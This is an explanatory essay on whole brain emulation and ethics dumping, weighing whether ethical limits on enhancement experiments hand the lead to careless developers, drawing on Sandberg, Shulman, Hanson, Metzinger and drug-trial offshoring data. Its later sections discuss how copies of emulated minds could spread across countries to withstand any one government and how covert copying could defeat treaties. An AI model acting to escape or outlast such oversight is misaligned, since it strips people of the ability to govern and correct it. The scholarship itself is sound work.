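# Ethics Dumping and Brain Emulation: Does Restraint Give the Lead to the Least Careful Developers?

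## Brain emulations and experiments to improve them

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the workings of a particular brain into software. The resulting computer model, called an emulation, would be detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and researchers in the field work mostly on worms, flies, young fish and mice. A human emulation may be a person, and making it more intelligent would require experimenting on it. A careful developer would adopt rules for such experiments, but a careless one could ignore them or move the work to a country that has none, a practice that research ethicists call ethics dumping. Some writers conclude that restraint only gives the lead to the least scrupulous developers.

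### What goes into an emulation

The usual method proposed for emulating a brain comes from Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher who trained as a computational neuroscientist. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes three steps: scanning the structure of one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation gives them through the same internal causes. The report uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style and opinions but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out. An emulation would find the memory or report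 that it had none.

The scan has to show which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Researchers fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section under an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron through the stack. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome, and a human one would cover 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion connections. The procedure destroys the brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, argues that physics probably rules out scanning a living brain in comparable detail. So a person who wants to become an emulation has to give up their biological brain. *Uploading the Mind*, an interview-based Live Science article on Sandberg's work, compares this to assisted suicide with unknown odds of success.

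Besides a wiring diagram, an emulation needs rules for how the neurons behave, which the memo calls functionalization. It compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, and functionalization to knowing how the network computes with those weights and how they change. The rules cover several timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and biophysicists understand this well. Connections strengthen or weaken briefly over fractions of a second and more durably over minutes and hours. Over days and weeks, the brain grows new connections and prunes old ones. The slower the process, the less researchers know about it. To learn the slow rules directly, a researcher would need to watch the same connection in an intact brain for days, but the methods with high enough resolution destroy the tissue.

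Most existing models therefore leave the slow rules out. The result is a frozen emulation, which might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but cannot learn or form a memory. Researchers hoping to improve an emulation cannot use a frozen one to test whether a change has made it a better learner.

The third ingredient is computing. The memo estimates that one human emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and run at no more than about five times human speed.

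### Where the work stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their report and an essay by its project lead, the physician Max Schons, describe the five brains that the field studies most as follows.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, for about ten individuals | basic movement in a simulated body |
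| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | single circuits, such as eye movement |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, almost all of it unchecked | whole-brain scale, with guessed wiring |

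Scientists published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but four decades later there is still no faithful emulation of it. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, attributes this to missing data on neural activity. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons while it is held still and less than a third while it crawls, because no current algorithm can track its twisting body. Sceptics often cite the worm as evidence against brain emulation. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to record than large ones, which is fair, but nobody has yet shown the full method working on any animal.

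In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems claimed the first successful brain emulation, of a fruit fly, and released a video of the simulated fly walking, grooming and feeding. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections drove the body, and the company's chief executive spoke of an uploaded fly. The Carboncopies Foundation advocates brain emulation, but its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the walking and grooming were routines already written into the simulated body, and that the brain model only switched them on. Random noise fed into such a body could also look like a fly. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon's chief executive conceded part of this, saying the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body.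 Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model also lacks any rule for changing its connections, so the simulated fly remembers nothing.

In the largest attempt to emulate a human brain, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024. Schons reports that the simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of biological time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells.

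Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s. He calls the last two dates optimistic, and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, pooled from many people and without any particular person's memories. An emulation of a specific person would come later.

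That forecast assumes that AI will not speed the work up much, because handling tissue cannot be rushed. The memo gives the same dates if AI stalls, but also considers what would happen if an AI able to do any human intellectual work arrived tomorrow. Some physical stages would remain, largely in sequence: experiments on cultured neurons (3 to 12 months), trials on mice (2 to 4 months) and the human scan (2 to 4 months). These total 7 to 20 months, though by the memo's estimate the whole project could take several years. Its rough calculations, made with an AI model's help, could easily be off by a large factor. Given how fast AI is moving, the second case still seems the better guide, and a human emulation could arrive well before the 2040s.

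### Why some people wanted emulations first

An emulation-first programme aims to reach human-level or better minds by emulating people, in the hope that those minds keep human values. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system built from scratch will share human aims, but an emulation of a decent person would at least start with that person's motives. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile called *Whole brain emulation* that draws on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, adds that people have long practice at understanding human minds, and that worm emulations would arrive before human ones and give society some warning. An online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, considers a narrower plan to emulate AI safety researchers and run them faster than their biological colleagues.

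The plan always had critics. Humans can be selfish and cruel, as 80,000 Hours notes, and their motives might change in a strange digital environment. Emulations might also only delay stronger kinds of AI, so the world would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a finished emulation could raise its own intelligence and help protect humanity, but that a project is much more likely to solve only 5% to 95% of the problem, which would mostly teach AI developers new techniques.

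AI systems built without brain scans now do a wide range of skilled intellectual work, while no laboratory has a validated emulation of a worm. Schons writes that he came to the subject hoping to make AI safer and is now less sure that emulations would help, given the speed of AI development. The memo finds essentially no overlap between the expected dates for the two technologies, and argues that emulations could matter to AI safety only if a global moratorium delayed other AI long enough for emulations to mature.

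The emulation-first programme therefore depends on a pause, but other motives for emulating brains do not. Zanichelli and colleagues mention basic neuroscience and the rapid testing of psychiatric treatments, and either could lead a laboratory to make altered emulations and see what happens.

### An enhancement experiment, step by step

A faithful emulation is about as able as the person it came from. To make a more able one, a team has to change the model. No theory of the brain is good enough to predict which changes would help, so the team has to try them.

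1. The team saves the emulation: every connection strength and every cell's state at one moment. From that file it can start a copy, a second instance with the same memories up to the moment of saving.
2. It alters the copy's model. It might add neurons to one region of the cortex, or change the rule by which connections strengthen, much as a drug does in a living brain. The altered copy is a variant. A sensible team makes many variants at once and keeps an unaltered copy for comparison.
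3. It runs each variant in a simulated body and surroundings, because a brain cut off from any senses would not work normally. An hour may be enough to test quick reasoning. A change to memory or mood may take months of the variant's life to show.
4. It tests them, on problem-solving and learning, and also for signs that character or values have shifted.
5. It keeps the best variant, which becomes the starting point for the next round.
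6. It deletes the rest, or stores them without running them.

One such round, from design to verdict, is a cycle. Software teams do something similar every day and think nothing of it.

Most variants would probably be worse than the original. A brain is the product of long evolution and a lifetime of learning, and there are far more ways to upset it than to improve it. The memo gives examples of how small changes can affect the mind: benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. A person whose emulation had slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone on long-term medication, and a worse error could push the emulation into states that no biological brain can enter. The author thinks it quite possible that uploading someone would produce a mind that is in effect drunk or insane, even before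 anyone tried to improve it.

However, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so not every alteration would do damage. No one knows how many would. If, for illustration, one alteration in a hundred helped, a team that wanted ten successive improvements would run about a thousand variants, and in some 990 of them the change would do nothing or do harm.

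In a 2003 passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger asks what people would say to a proposal to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits for research. He was writing about conscious machines in general, and he argues that the first of them could be in the position of those infants, with no one to speak for them on any ethics committee.

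### The limits a careful developer might adopt

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014), a journal article, is the fullest early discussion of what developers owe to emulations. It proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which researchers should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. Sandberg applies the same caution to emulated people.

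In practice this means limiting how much emulated animals can suffer. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers give them virtual painkillers or leave the pain systems out of the model. The second option has a scientific drawback, because a brain without pain is no longer a faithful model of the original.

A person can consent to experiments before being scanned, and every copy will remember agreeing. But a variant wakes up with an altered mind and may want to stop, and a developer that takes consent seriously would have to let it. In the same interview, Sandberg left open whether a volunteer could accept an agonising or fatal test on the understanding that a backup will replace the copy that suffers. Present norms for self-experimentation rule this out, though he noted that ideas of acceptable risk have changed before. Where a mind does not exist yet, or cannot decide, someone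 else must decide for it. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, borrows the rule for newborn patients that whoever consents must have the patient's interests at heart and not mainly the success of the experiment. That would seem to exclude the developer, and it is one reason to want an outside review board.

Sandberg reasons that if doctors may not switch off a biological person in a given condition, nobody may switch off a damaged emulation in the same condition. A laboratory could therefore end up with a large number of emulated "patients" (his word, as quoted by BioEdge) who use up resources, contribute nothing to the research and have no realistic hope of a cure. Storing them without running them would use fewer resources, but he was unsure whether it is permissible. He points out that an emulation restored from a backup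 loses only its memories since the last save, which seems less bad than ordinary death. A deleted variant loses more, because restoring the original does not bring back the altered mind or anything it lived through.

The ethical limits a careful developer would accept are consent, a ceiling on suffering, outside review, and a ban on deleting failed variants. The Gizmodo article goes further and proposes a right not to be experimented upon, which would seem to end enhancement research on human emulations.

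All of this assumes that an emulation can be harmed, which nobody can show. Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software suffers until someone builds a human emulation and asks it. Even then the answer may not help much, because an emulation that faithfully reproduces a person's behaviour will say it is conscious, as the person would have, whether or not it feels anything. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025), which covers whole brain emulation, treats the mistreatment of AI systems that merit moral consideration as a danger alongside the one that unaligned systems pose to humanity.

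The moral case for limiting enhancement experiments depends on whether emulations can be harmed. If they can, every such experiment is done on subjects, at least one for each variant. Otherwise the experiments are software testing, and a developer that ignores the limits wrongs no emulation.

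## What counts as ethics dumping

Research ethicists developed the idea of ethics dumping around fieldwork and medical trials in poor countries, and it fits emulations only in part.

### Where the term comes from

The term "ethics dumping" first appeared in the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2014–2015* (2013), a plan for spending EU research money. One of its calls for proposals, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, offered about €2 million for a project on the export of "research practices that would not be accepted in Europe on ethical grounds". The Commission adopted the plan in December 2013, but the call belongs to 2014, which is probably why authors disagree about the year the term first appeared.

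The word "dumping" comes from trade, where it means selling goods abroad for less than they sell for at home to gain an advantage in the foreign market. Cook, Chatfield and Schroeder, in *Promoting equity and preventing exploitation in international research*, note that the word has similar connotations in research. The Commission had competition in mind as well as research subjects. In its call, it looked forward to high standards spreading worldwide and creating a "level playing field" for research.

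By 2016 the Commission was defining ethics dumping as sensitive research that European organisations conduct outside the EU in a way Europe would not accept. Neither wording requires the host country to be poor, though the call mentioned that the risk was higher in low-income countries. Poverty became part of the test when the project that won the money, called TRUST, began to collect real cases for a code of conduct. Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Dumping*, report that every case met all of these criteria:

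1. It was an international collaborative project in a low- or middle-income country, with at least one partner from a high-income country.
2. It included an activity that the country of the high-income researcher's home institution would consider unethical, prohibit or severely restrict.
3. It harmed or exploited research participants, local researchers, local communities, institutions in the poorer country, animals or the environment.

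Only the second of these is in the Commission's own definition. The third matters for emulations because its list includes animals, so a case does not need a human victim. Doubt about whether an emulation is a person would therefore not rule a case out. A researcher would only have to be able to harm or exploit the emulation.

### Deliberate dumping and ignorance

In 2013 the British press reported that a neuroscientist at a UK university was experimenting on primates in Nairobi. He was looking for treatments for conditions such as stroke and spinal cord injury, and he acknowledged that Britain would not have allowed the work. The Nairobi facility also used wild-caught animals, which British rules forbid. Schroeder and colleagues classify this as a double standard, the kind of dumping in which a researcher typically knows the rule and goes where it does not apply.

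Other cases involve no such intention. Four San elders in Namibia, none of whom could read, provided samples for a genome study that *Nature* published in 2010. The research team had approval from ethics committees in three countries and said it had recorded each elder's consent on video. But it had not approached the organisations that represent the San, and a supplement to the paper contained remarks that San leaders found insulting. In *What is ethics dumping?*, Schroeder uses the case as an example of researchers who do not know how to work properly in another region. She also describes researchers who apply lower standards because they believe they are helping. Her example is a US-funded study of cervical cancer prevention in India that left 141,000 women unscreened for comparison, 254 of whom died of the disease.

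Schroeder and her co-authors hold that ignorance is no excuse, because an unintended injury does just as much harm. The remedies differ, though, because training and local partners can help a researcher who does not know better but do nothing about one who moved to escape a rule. The argument that restraint favours the least careful developers concerns the second kind of researcher.

An emulation developer could claim a different kind of ignorance, since nobody knows whether an emulation can suffer. That might excuse a team working where no one had raised the question, but it would be a weak excuse for a team that moved abroad because its home regulator had decided to treat emulations as if they could suffer.

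### Practices that look similar

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to operate because the rules are lighter, whether or not anyone is wronged. The philosopher Luciano Floridi comes close to this idea when he discusses firms that move their research to a less demanding country. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), he suggests that developing self-driving cars in some American states might count as dumping. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to be in control at all times, but the United States is not a party to it, and several states have passed laws for automated vehicles. Calling this dumping seems too broad, because the people who share the road with the cars elected the legislators who accepted the risk and can vote them out.

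Arbitrage and dumping are often hard to tell apart by looking at where research goes. Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022), in *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California*, compared clinical trial registrations before and after May 2018, when the EU's data protection law took effect. Early-phase trials increased in countries without similar laws, and the increase tended to be larger where civil liberties were weaker. Industry-funded trials rose by 18% in those countries and did not change elsewhere. Yom-Tov and Ofran found no matching shift in the nationality of authors, and concluded that the investigators had stayed in their original countries. They admit that they cannot prove the laws caused the move. Hong Kong had one of the largest increases, so they propose that the definition of ethics dumping should include rich places with weak protections. But registration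 data cannot show whether any participant was worse off, so the shift may have been only arbitrage.

Ethics dumping differs from a race to the bottom, in which governments or firms lower their own standards because others have lower ones. Dumping can happen without any country changing its rules. It could start a race if a host government noticed that loose rules were attracting laboratories and loosened them further. In *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, Liao, Ma and Lei (2023) describe what they consider a misunderstanding of scientific ethics among some researchers in China, who believe that fewer ethical restrictions allow the country to overtake the West. That belief leads to a race to the bottom only if governments act on it.

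Emigration is harder to classify. According to Liao and colleagues, the surgeon Sergio Canavero proposed a human head transplant to his university in Turin, which dismissed him. Knowing that no country in Europe or North America would approve the operation, he found a partner at Harbin Medical University. The two reported a transplant between corpses, and China's National Health Commission then stopped the planned trial on living people. Liao and colleagues count this as a case of dumping that China prevented. But by then Canavero had no home institution whose rules he was evading, and the usual criteria require one. A scientist who settles abroad, works for a local employer and answers to local law is no longer exporting research. If the laboratory at home still pays for the work or owns the results, the move looks more like dumping.

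Countries may also disagree about what is ethical. Research Professional News describes scientists who go abroad to edit the genes of human embryos in ways their own national ethics bodies do not condone as an example of dumping. But a country could decide, after careful public debate, to permit embryo research that its neighbour forbids. Under a definition that always takes the visitor's home rules as the standard, that country would count as a dumping ground. Such a definition would also come close to the patronising attitude that Schroeder and colleagues list among the causes of dumping.

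One way to tell a defensible choice from a gap in protection is to ask who helped make the rule. According to *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, the main problem is unequal power, which leaves the people affected unable to negotiate or uphold practices that match their own values. If the citizens of a permissive country have weighed a risk that they themselves will bear, a foreign researcher who follows their rules is not obviously engaged in ethics dumping. But unless the country gives an emulation some political standing, the citizens will be accepting risks on behalf of someone who had no say.

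### Four hard cases

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Liao and colleagues treat the affair as a leading example of ethics dumping in China, because he had discussed his plans with several American scientists, and his former supervisor at an American university was present when he explained the trial to couples. However, He Jiankui was working in his own country and breaking its rules. Liao and colleagues report that he forged his ethics approval and defied a government ban. Since he exported nothing, his part was ordinary misconduct. "Dumping" could describe only his former supervisor's part, and only if the supervisor helped to carry out research that the United States would not have allowed. Hearing about the plan, or even encouraging it, does not make someone a partner in the project.

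Suppose instead that a local firm, in a country with no rules on emulations, runs thousands of variants with its own money and staff. This is not dumping, however badly the variants fare, because the firm has no stricter home rules to escape. European funders' grant conditions would not affect it either. Floridi's definition of digital ethics dumping also concerns customers, since it covers importing the results of unethical research as well as exporting the research. He compares this with countries that ban growing genetically modified crops but allow importing them. A country that banned enhancement experiments and then bought the improved emulations would be doing much the same. But his definition joins the export and the import with an "and", so buying from a firm that was always local meets only half of it.

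In a third case, staff at a European laboratory send a saved emulation to a data centre in a permissive country and run variants of it remotely. They design the experiment and read the results without leaving their own country. The Commission's definition refers to research conducted outside the EU, and it is unclear whether this case qualifies. Floridi's wording covers the export of research activities and does not require researchers to travel. That seems the better approach, because the variants undergo the experiment where the servers are, and dumping depends on the protection available there. But if the home country's law still binds the staff, moving the servers does not exempt them, and they are simply breaking the law.

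Finally, the emulation might agree to be moved. Its consent would not change what the home country allows, but it could remove the exploitation, depending on how free the emulation was to refuse. Similarly, a biological patient who travels abroad for a treatment that is illegal at home is not a victim of dumping. Cook and colleagues quote a Commission text that describes exploitation as treating other people's vulnerabilities "as opportunities to advance our own interests or projects". They also report that some people in India volunteered for clinical trials to get health care. An emulation could face similar pressure if its developer owned the hardware and the alternative to moving was storage. *A survey in Mexico about ethics dumping in clinical research* includes lack of voluntariness and undue inducement among the risks of exploitation, and either would apply here.

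For the agreement to count, the emulation would need independent advice, a way to return and the option of continuing to run at home. Even then, it could agree only for itself, and a variant that wanted to stop would be in a country where nobody has to honor that wish.

### When the host is rich and the subjects are data

Definitions of ethics dumping differ on which countries can be hosts. Schroeder and colleagues require a low- or middle-income country, while Nordling (2018), in *Europe's biggest research fund cracks down on 'ethics dumping'*, requires only "a foreign setting with laxer ethical rules". The broader definition suits emulation better. If one human emulation needs 10,000 or more high-end AI chips, the host will probably be a country with large data centres and plenty of electricity, and it may be richer than the developer's own. The developer also doesn't need to find subjects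 there, because it can bring them as files.

Most of the groups that Schroeder and colleagues list as victims are then unharmed, and an inspector looking for the usual signs of dumping would find none. The local technicians earn good wages. The laboratory takes no blood from villagers and does not override any community's customs. If the host country's ethics committees don't review software, the project does not add to their workload.

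That leaves the emulations themselves, and moving them makes their position worse. Cook and colleagues quote a definition of vulnerability as facing a likely harm without the means to protect oneself. The farmers and sex workers in the TRUST cases were vulnerable before any researcher arrived, but an emulation with legal protection at home becomes vulnerable when its developer sends it somewhere without any. The developer then exploits a vulnerability it created, which seems at least as bad as exploiting one that already existed. This assumes that emulations can be harmed. If they can't, moving them is only regulatory arbitrage.

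The trade meaning of "dumping" also applies. A company that sells abroad below its home price takes business from competitors, and a developer that moves its experiments to avoid ethical limits may gain time on rivals that keep to them.

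## The argument that restraint favours the least careful developers

A developer that saves time by ignoring ethical limits does not automatically win anything. The argument that it will end up ahead has five premises, which writers on emulation have mostly put forward separately since the 1990s:

1. Ethical limits slow enhancement.
2. Experiments without limits yield improvements that work.
3. Some capable developers would work without limits, either at home or by moving abroad.
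4. A lead in enhancement turns into lasting power.
5. No rule binds every developer.

If all five hold, the careless developers end up ahead of the careful ones.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for a weak conclusion, that a developer that keeps to ethical limits gets its improved emulation later than it could have, even if it has no rivals. The strong conclusion, that careless developers win, requires all five premises. The two conclusions are easy to confuse. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all the premises hold is then 64% for the weak conclusion and about 33% for the strong one.

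The premises also leave out how far behind the careless developer starts. If a careful developer has a three-year lead and its limits delay it by two years, it still finishes first, as long as both otherwise work at the same pace.

### Shulman's version

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives the most complete version of this argument. A superorganism, in his sense, is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group can copy and delete its members freely, which Shulman thinks would make it much more productive than emulations that want to go on existing.

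A team could get part of the gain by saving an emulation when it is rested and focused, starting a copy whenever a short task comes up, and deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

He expects more from enhancement experiments, such as altering the software or trying different kinds of teaching on thousands or millions of copies. He calls the ability to delete the failures "essential" because they take up computing power that the next experiments need.

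Competition would magnify these gains. Emulations are cheap to copy, so Shulman expects their wages in an unregulated market to fall until they only just cover the rent of the computers they run on. A group that is even modestly more productive can then outbid the others for computers, and an emulation that refuses deletion can no longer afford to run.

A government could forbid all this within its borders, but Shulman argues that doing so would put the country at a disadvantage in international competition. Drawing on economic models, he suggests that an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks, so small differences in growth rate would soon produce large differences in size. If two economies started equal and one doubled every four weeks and the other every five, the first would be about six times as large after a year. With doubling times of 24 and 30 years, reaching the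 same ratio would take about three centuries. Other countries might therefore abandon their rules to keep up, or the less regulated country might spread its values as it grew, including by military means. Shulman makes an exception for global governance strong enough to control the competition.

A superorganism could outcompete everyone else without being cruel or violating consent, because its members agree to their own deletion. In Shulman's account, the limit that would most disadvantage a careful developer is a ban on deleting failed variants.

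### Four routes to the same result

Careless work could come to dominate in four ways, and they do not all depend on the same premises.

The simplest way for a careless developer to take the lead is to overtake a careful one by completing more cycles in the same time. Bradley and Saad imagine a company called OpenMind that mistreats an emulation named Emma while training her to be safe and useful. They suggest OpenMind could defend itself by claiming that if it took the time to treat Emma ethically, less ethical rivals would get there first and the result would be far worse for emulations. They reject this defence, partly because it creates the race that OpenMind fears. The defence is also about how emulations fare, whereas Shulman is mainly concerned with who ends up in power.

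The economist Robin Hanson gave an early form of the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He considered crude ways of changing emulations' values, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, with each experiment rerun from the same saved state. He did not recommend this, but thought if such methods worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them". He also suspected nobody would need them, because human values are already varied and flexible enough to meet the demand. Without a world government or strong international agreements, he argued, a ban on emulation would only delay it until some country went ahead. By then computers would be cheaper, so the first emulations could run faster and in more copies, and would have a greater advantage over later ones.

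A developer can escape the limits by moving abroad, without defeating them politically. *Fifteen Recommendations* (Metzinger, 2018) argued that competition would very likely reduce the safety of AI research, because the work would move to countries with low safety standards and little political transparency. A later and longer version, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, compared this to tax evasion by corporations. The comparison suits emulation research better than most research, because a developer can send its research subjects abroad as files.

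Metzinger was writing about AI safety in general, though in the same papers he calls for a ban on research that might create artificial consciousness. He describes a race to the bottom, but one country that never had any standards might be enough to cause the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about robot-built factories, arguing that a single country that waived its permit rules and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. Copies can also end up in permissive countries after a sale. Bradley and Saad point out that even if OpenMind sold Emma only where she had adequate representation, it could not guarantee that she would stay there.

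In the third route, erosion, careful developers see a rival gaining on them, or think they do, and lower their own standards until there is little difference between them and the rival. This can happen even if no careless developer wins. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study of AI developers, describes how competitive pressure can weaken ethical oversight without anyone rejecting ethics. The people responsible for ethics remain visible in the organisation but have no authority over its decisions. An emulation laboratory's review board could easily lose its authority in the same way. Shulman expects something similar among emulations themselves, because competition could force most groups to adopt alterations that raise both productivity and the risk of insanity or changed values.

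Erosion depends on what developers believe. A laboratory convinced that a careless rival is about to pass it may drop its limits even if the rival is years behind and running useless experiments. Careful developers could therefore disappear even if premises 2 and 4 are both false.

Self-selection can happen even in a careful programme with no rivals. An emulation that volunteers as the starting point for enhancement experiments knows that the team will make many variants of it and that most will be damaged. Anyone horrified by that will refuse, so the volunteers will tend to be people it does not trouble, and they may also worry less about their values changing during enhancement. Every later generation descends from them. Selection begins even earlier, with scanning, which destroys the brain and may fail in the first attempts, so the first emulations will probably be unusually willing to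 take risks. There could also be some selection for caution, if people who want to become emulations tend to be concerned about the dangers of AI.

A consent rule makes this filter stricter because it lets the reluctant leave, and market pressure would add to the effect. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, and evolution to favour emulations that see losing a copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard when an unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Even a law that bound every developer would not prevent self-selection unless it also controlled who could volunteer.

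### Evidence that would bear on each premise

The delay that ethical limits add to enhancement depends on which limits a developer adopts. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that a developer could commit while making an emulation safe, including deception, confinement, surveillance and the stunting of its abilities. A developer that had to avoid all ten might be unable to proceed. With a shorter list, the delays that review boards and research bans have caused elsewhere give a rough guide to how much time the limits would add to each cycle. The effect of a ban on deletion also depends on its wording, because a team allowed to store failed variants without running them frees the same processors as one that deletes them.

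The obvious historical evidence on whether careless experiments yield improvements that work is the record of unethical experiments on people, and whether other scientists could use the results. Emulated animals would provide a closer test. Researchers could count how many alterations in a thousand improve an emulated mouse, and check whether the improved mice have damage that the first tests missed. Computing power could also limit experiments on human emulations. If one human emulation occupies 10,000 to 40,000 high-end chips, running a thousand variants at once would take 10 million to 40 million, and the millions of copies in Shulman's example would be far out of reach for careful and careless developers alike.

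The record of drug companies and scientists who moved abroad or broke the rules is evidence about whether some developers would be willing to work without limits. Many people might be willing to run unethical experiments on emulations, but few of them could pay for a human scan and 10,000 chips. The conduct of the organisations that could pay is therefore better evidence than the number of countries without rules.

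Whether a lead lasts depends partly on how fast emulations run. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon said that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the nuclear bomb. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, she said, a four-year lead would provide four thousand years of working time. She meant that a careful leader could spend that time on safety, but a careless leader would have it too. At five times human speed, the ceiling in the LessWrong memo, the same lead would provide only twenty years. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

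A lead is also worth less if others can copy it. Shulman expects some improvements to work only on the emulation in which they were discovered, and others to work on any emulation. The more of them are specific to one individual, the more the advantage accumulates. If most are general, a careful developer could adopt them without repeating the experiments, though it would then be using the results of research it had refused to do. A developer whose emulations are easy to steal would also not stay ahead for long, and Eckersley and Sandberg think the dangers of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

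No treaty yet governs enhancement experiments on emulations, so the evidence on the last premise concerns whether one could work. Hanson doubted that even a world government could prevent covert copying, since cryptography might hide it. Bostrom and Shulman add that an organisation of selfless copies could withstand action by any one country by spreading across several.

The drug industry is a more hopeful example. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally do not race to the bottom on product safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes this to regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces, which make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. That may not carry over to enhancement experiments, because a deleted variant cannot sue as an injured patient can.

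Shulman himself thought that emulations could make treaties easier to enforce. Rival states could send joint inspection teams that include emulations loyal to each side, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they would not remember any secrets. But this requires emulations with reliably stable loyalties, so it would come too late to bind the developers of the first emulations.

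## What drug companies gained by moving trials abroad

Drug companies have been running trials abroad for decades. A company has to test a new drug on people before selling it, and the drug's patent runs down during the testing. Countries where testing is quicker, cheaper or less restricted are therefore attractive.

Schroeder and colleagues concluded from their case studies that researchers from rich countries carry out unethical research where laws and enforcement are weak. But they set out to collect cases of ethics dumping, so their collection cannot show how common it is or how much anyone gained from it.

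### How many trials moved, and where

*Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers the drugs and biologics (vaccines and other products made from living material) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in the 2008 fiscal year. Of 121 applications with usable information, 97 contained data from foreign sites, and ten contained no American data.

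| | Sites in the US | Foreign sites |
|---|---|---|
| Trial subjects | 67,169 | 232,532 |
| Trial sites | 5,459 | 6,485 |
| Sites the FDA inspected | 102 (1.9%) | 45 (0.7%) |

Of the subjects, 78% were abroad, but a single trial in Sweden accounts for almost 83,000 of them. Without that trial, the foreign share is about 69%. For drugs alone, it was 57%.

Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites. A company that moves a trial from Ohio to Germany may save money, but it hardly escapes ethical limits. Western Europe also had 58% of the foreign subjects, but excluding the Swedish trial lowers its share to about 35% and raises Central and South America's from 26% to about 40%. Latin America had only 7% of the foreign sites. Companies were opening most of their foreign sites in countries with strict rules and enrolling very large numbers of subjects at a few sites in poorer countries.

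Foreign doctors' share of the investigators in trials registered with the FDA more than doubled between 1998 and 2008. In 2009 Seth Glickman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the 20 largest American drug companies were running about a third of their late-stage trials entirely outside the United States.

More recent figures look different, mainly because of China. The data firm GlobalData counted about 7,000 new trials in China in 2024 and about 6,000 in the United States. Chinese companies run most of the Chinese trials to test their own drugs, so the total is weak evidence that trials moved there from stricter countries.

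### Cheaper staff and more patients

Glickman and colleagues quoted an industry executive who said that a first-rate academic hospital in India charged about $1,500 to $2,000 per patient, less than a tenth of the price at a second-tier American centre. Around the same time Jean-Pierre Garnier, then head of GlaxoSmithKline, estimated that a company with 60,000 patients in trials could save $600 million a year by moving half of them to places such as India and South America. Saving $18,000 on each of those 30,000 patients would total $540 million, so the difference in hospital prices is enough to explain nearly all of Garnier's figure.

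Those prices mostly reflect wages, but some of the difference may come from weaker protection. A sponsor saves money if it doesn't have to insure its subjects or treat their injuries. Schroeder and colleagues mention a Chinese participant who received no compensation for an injury that would have been compensated in a rich country.

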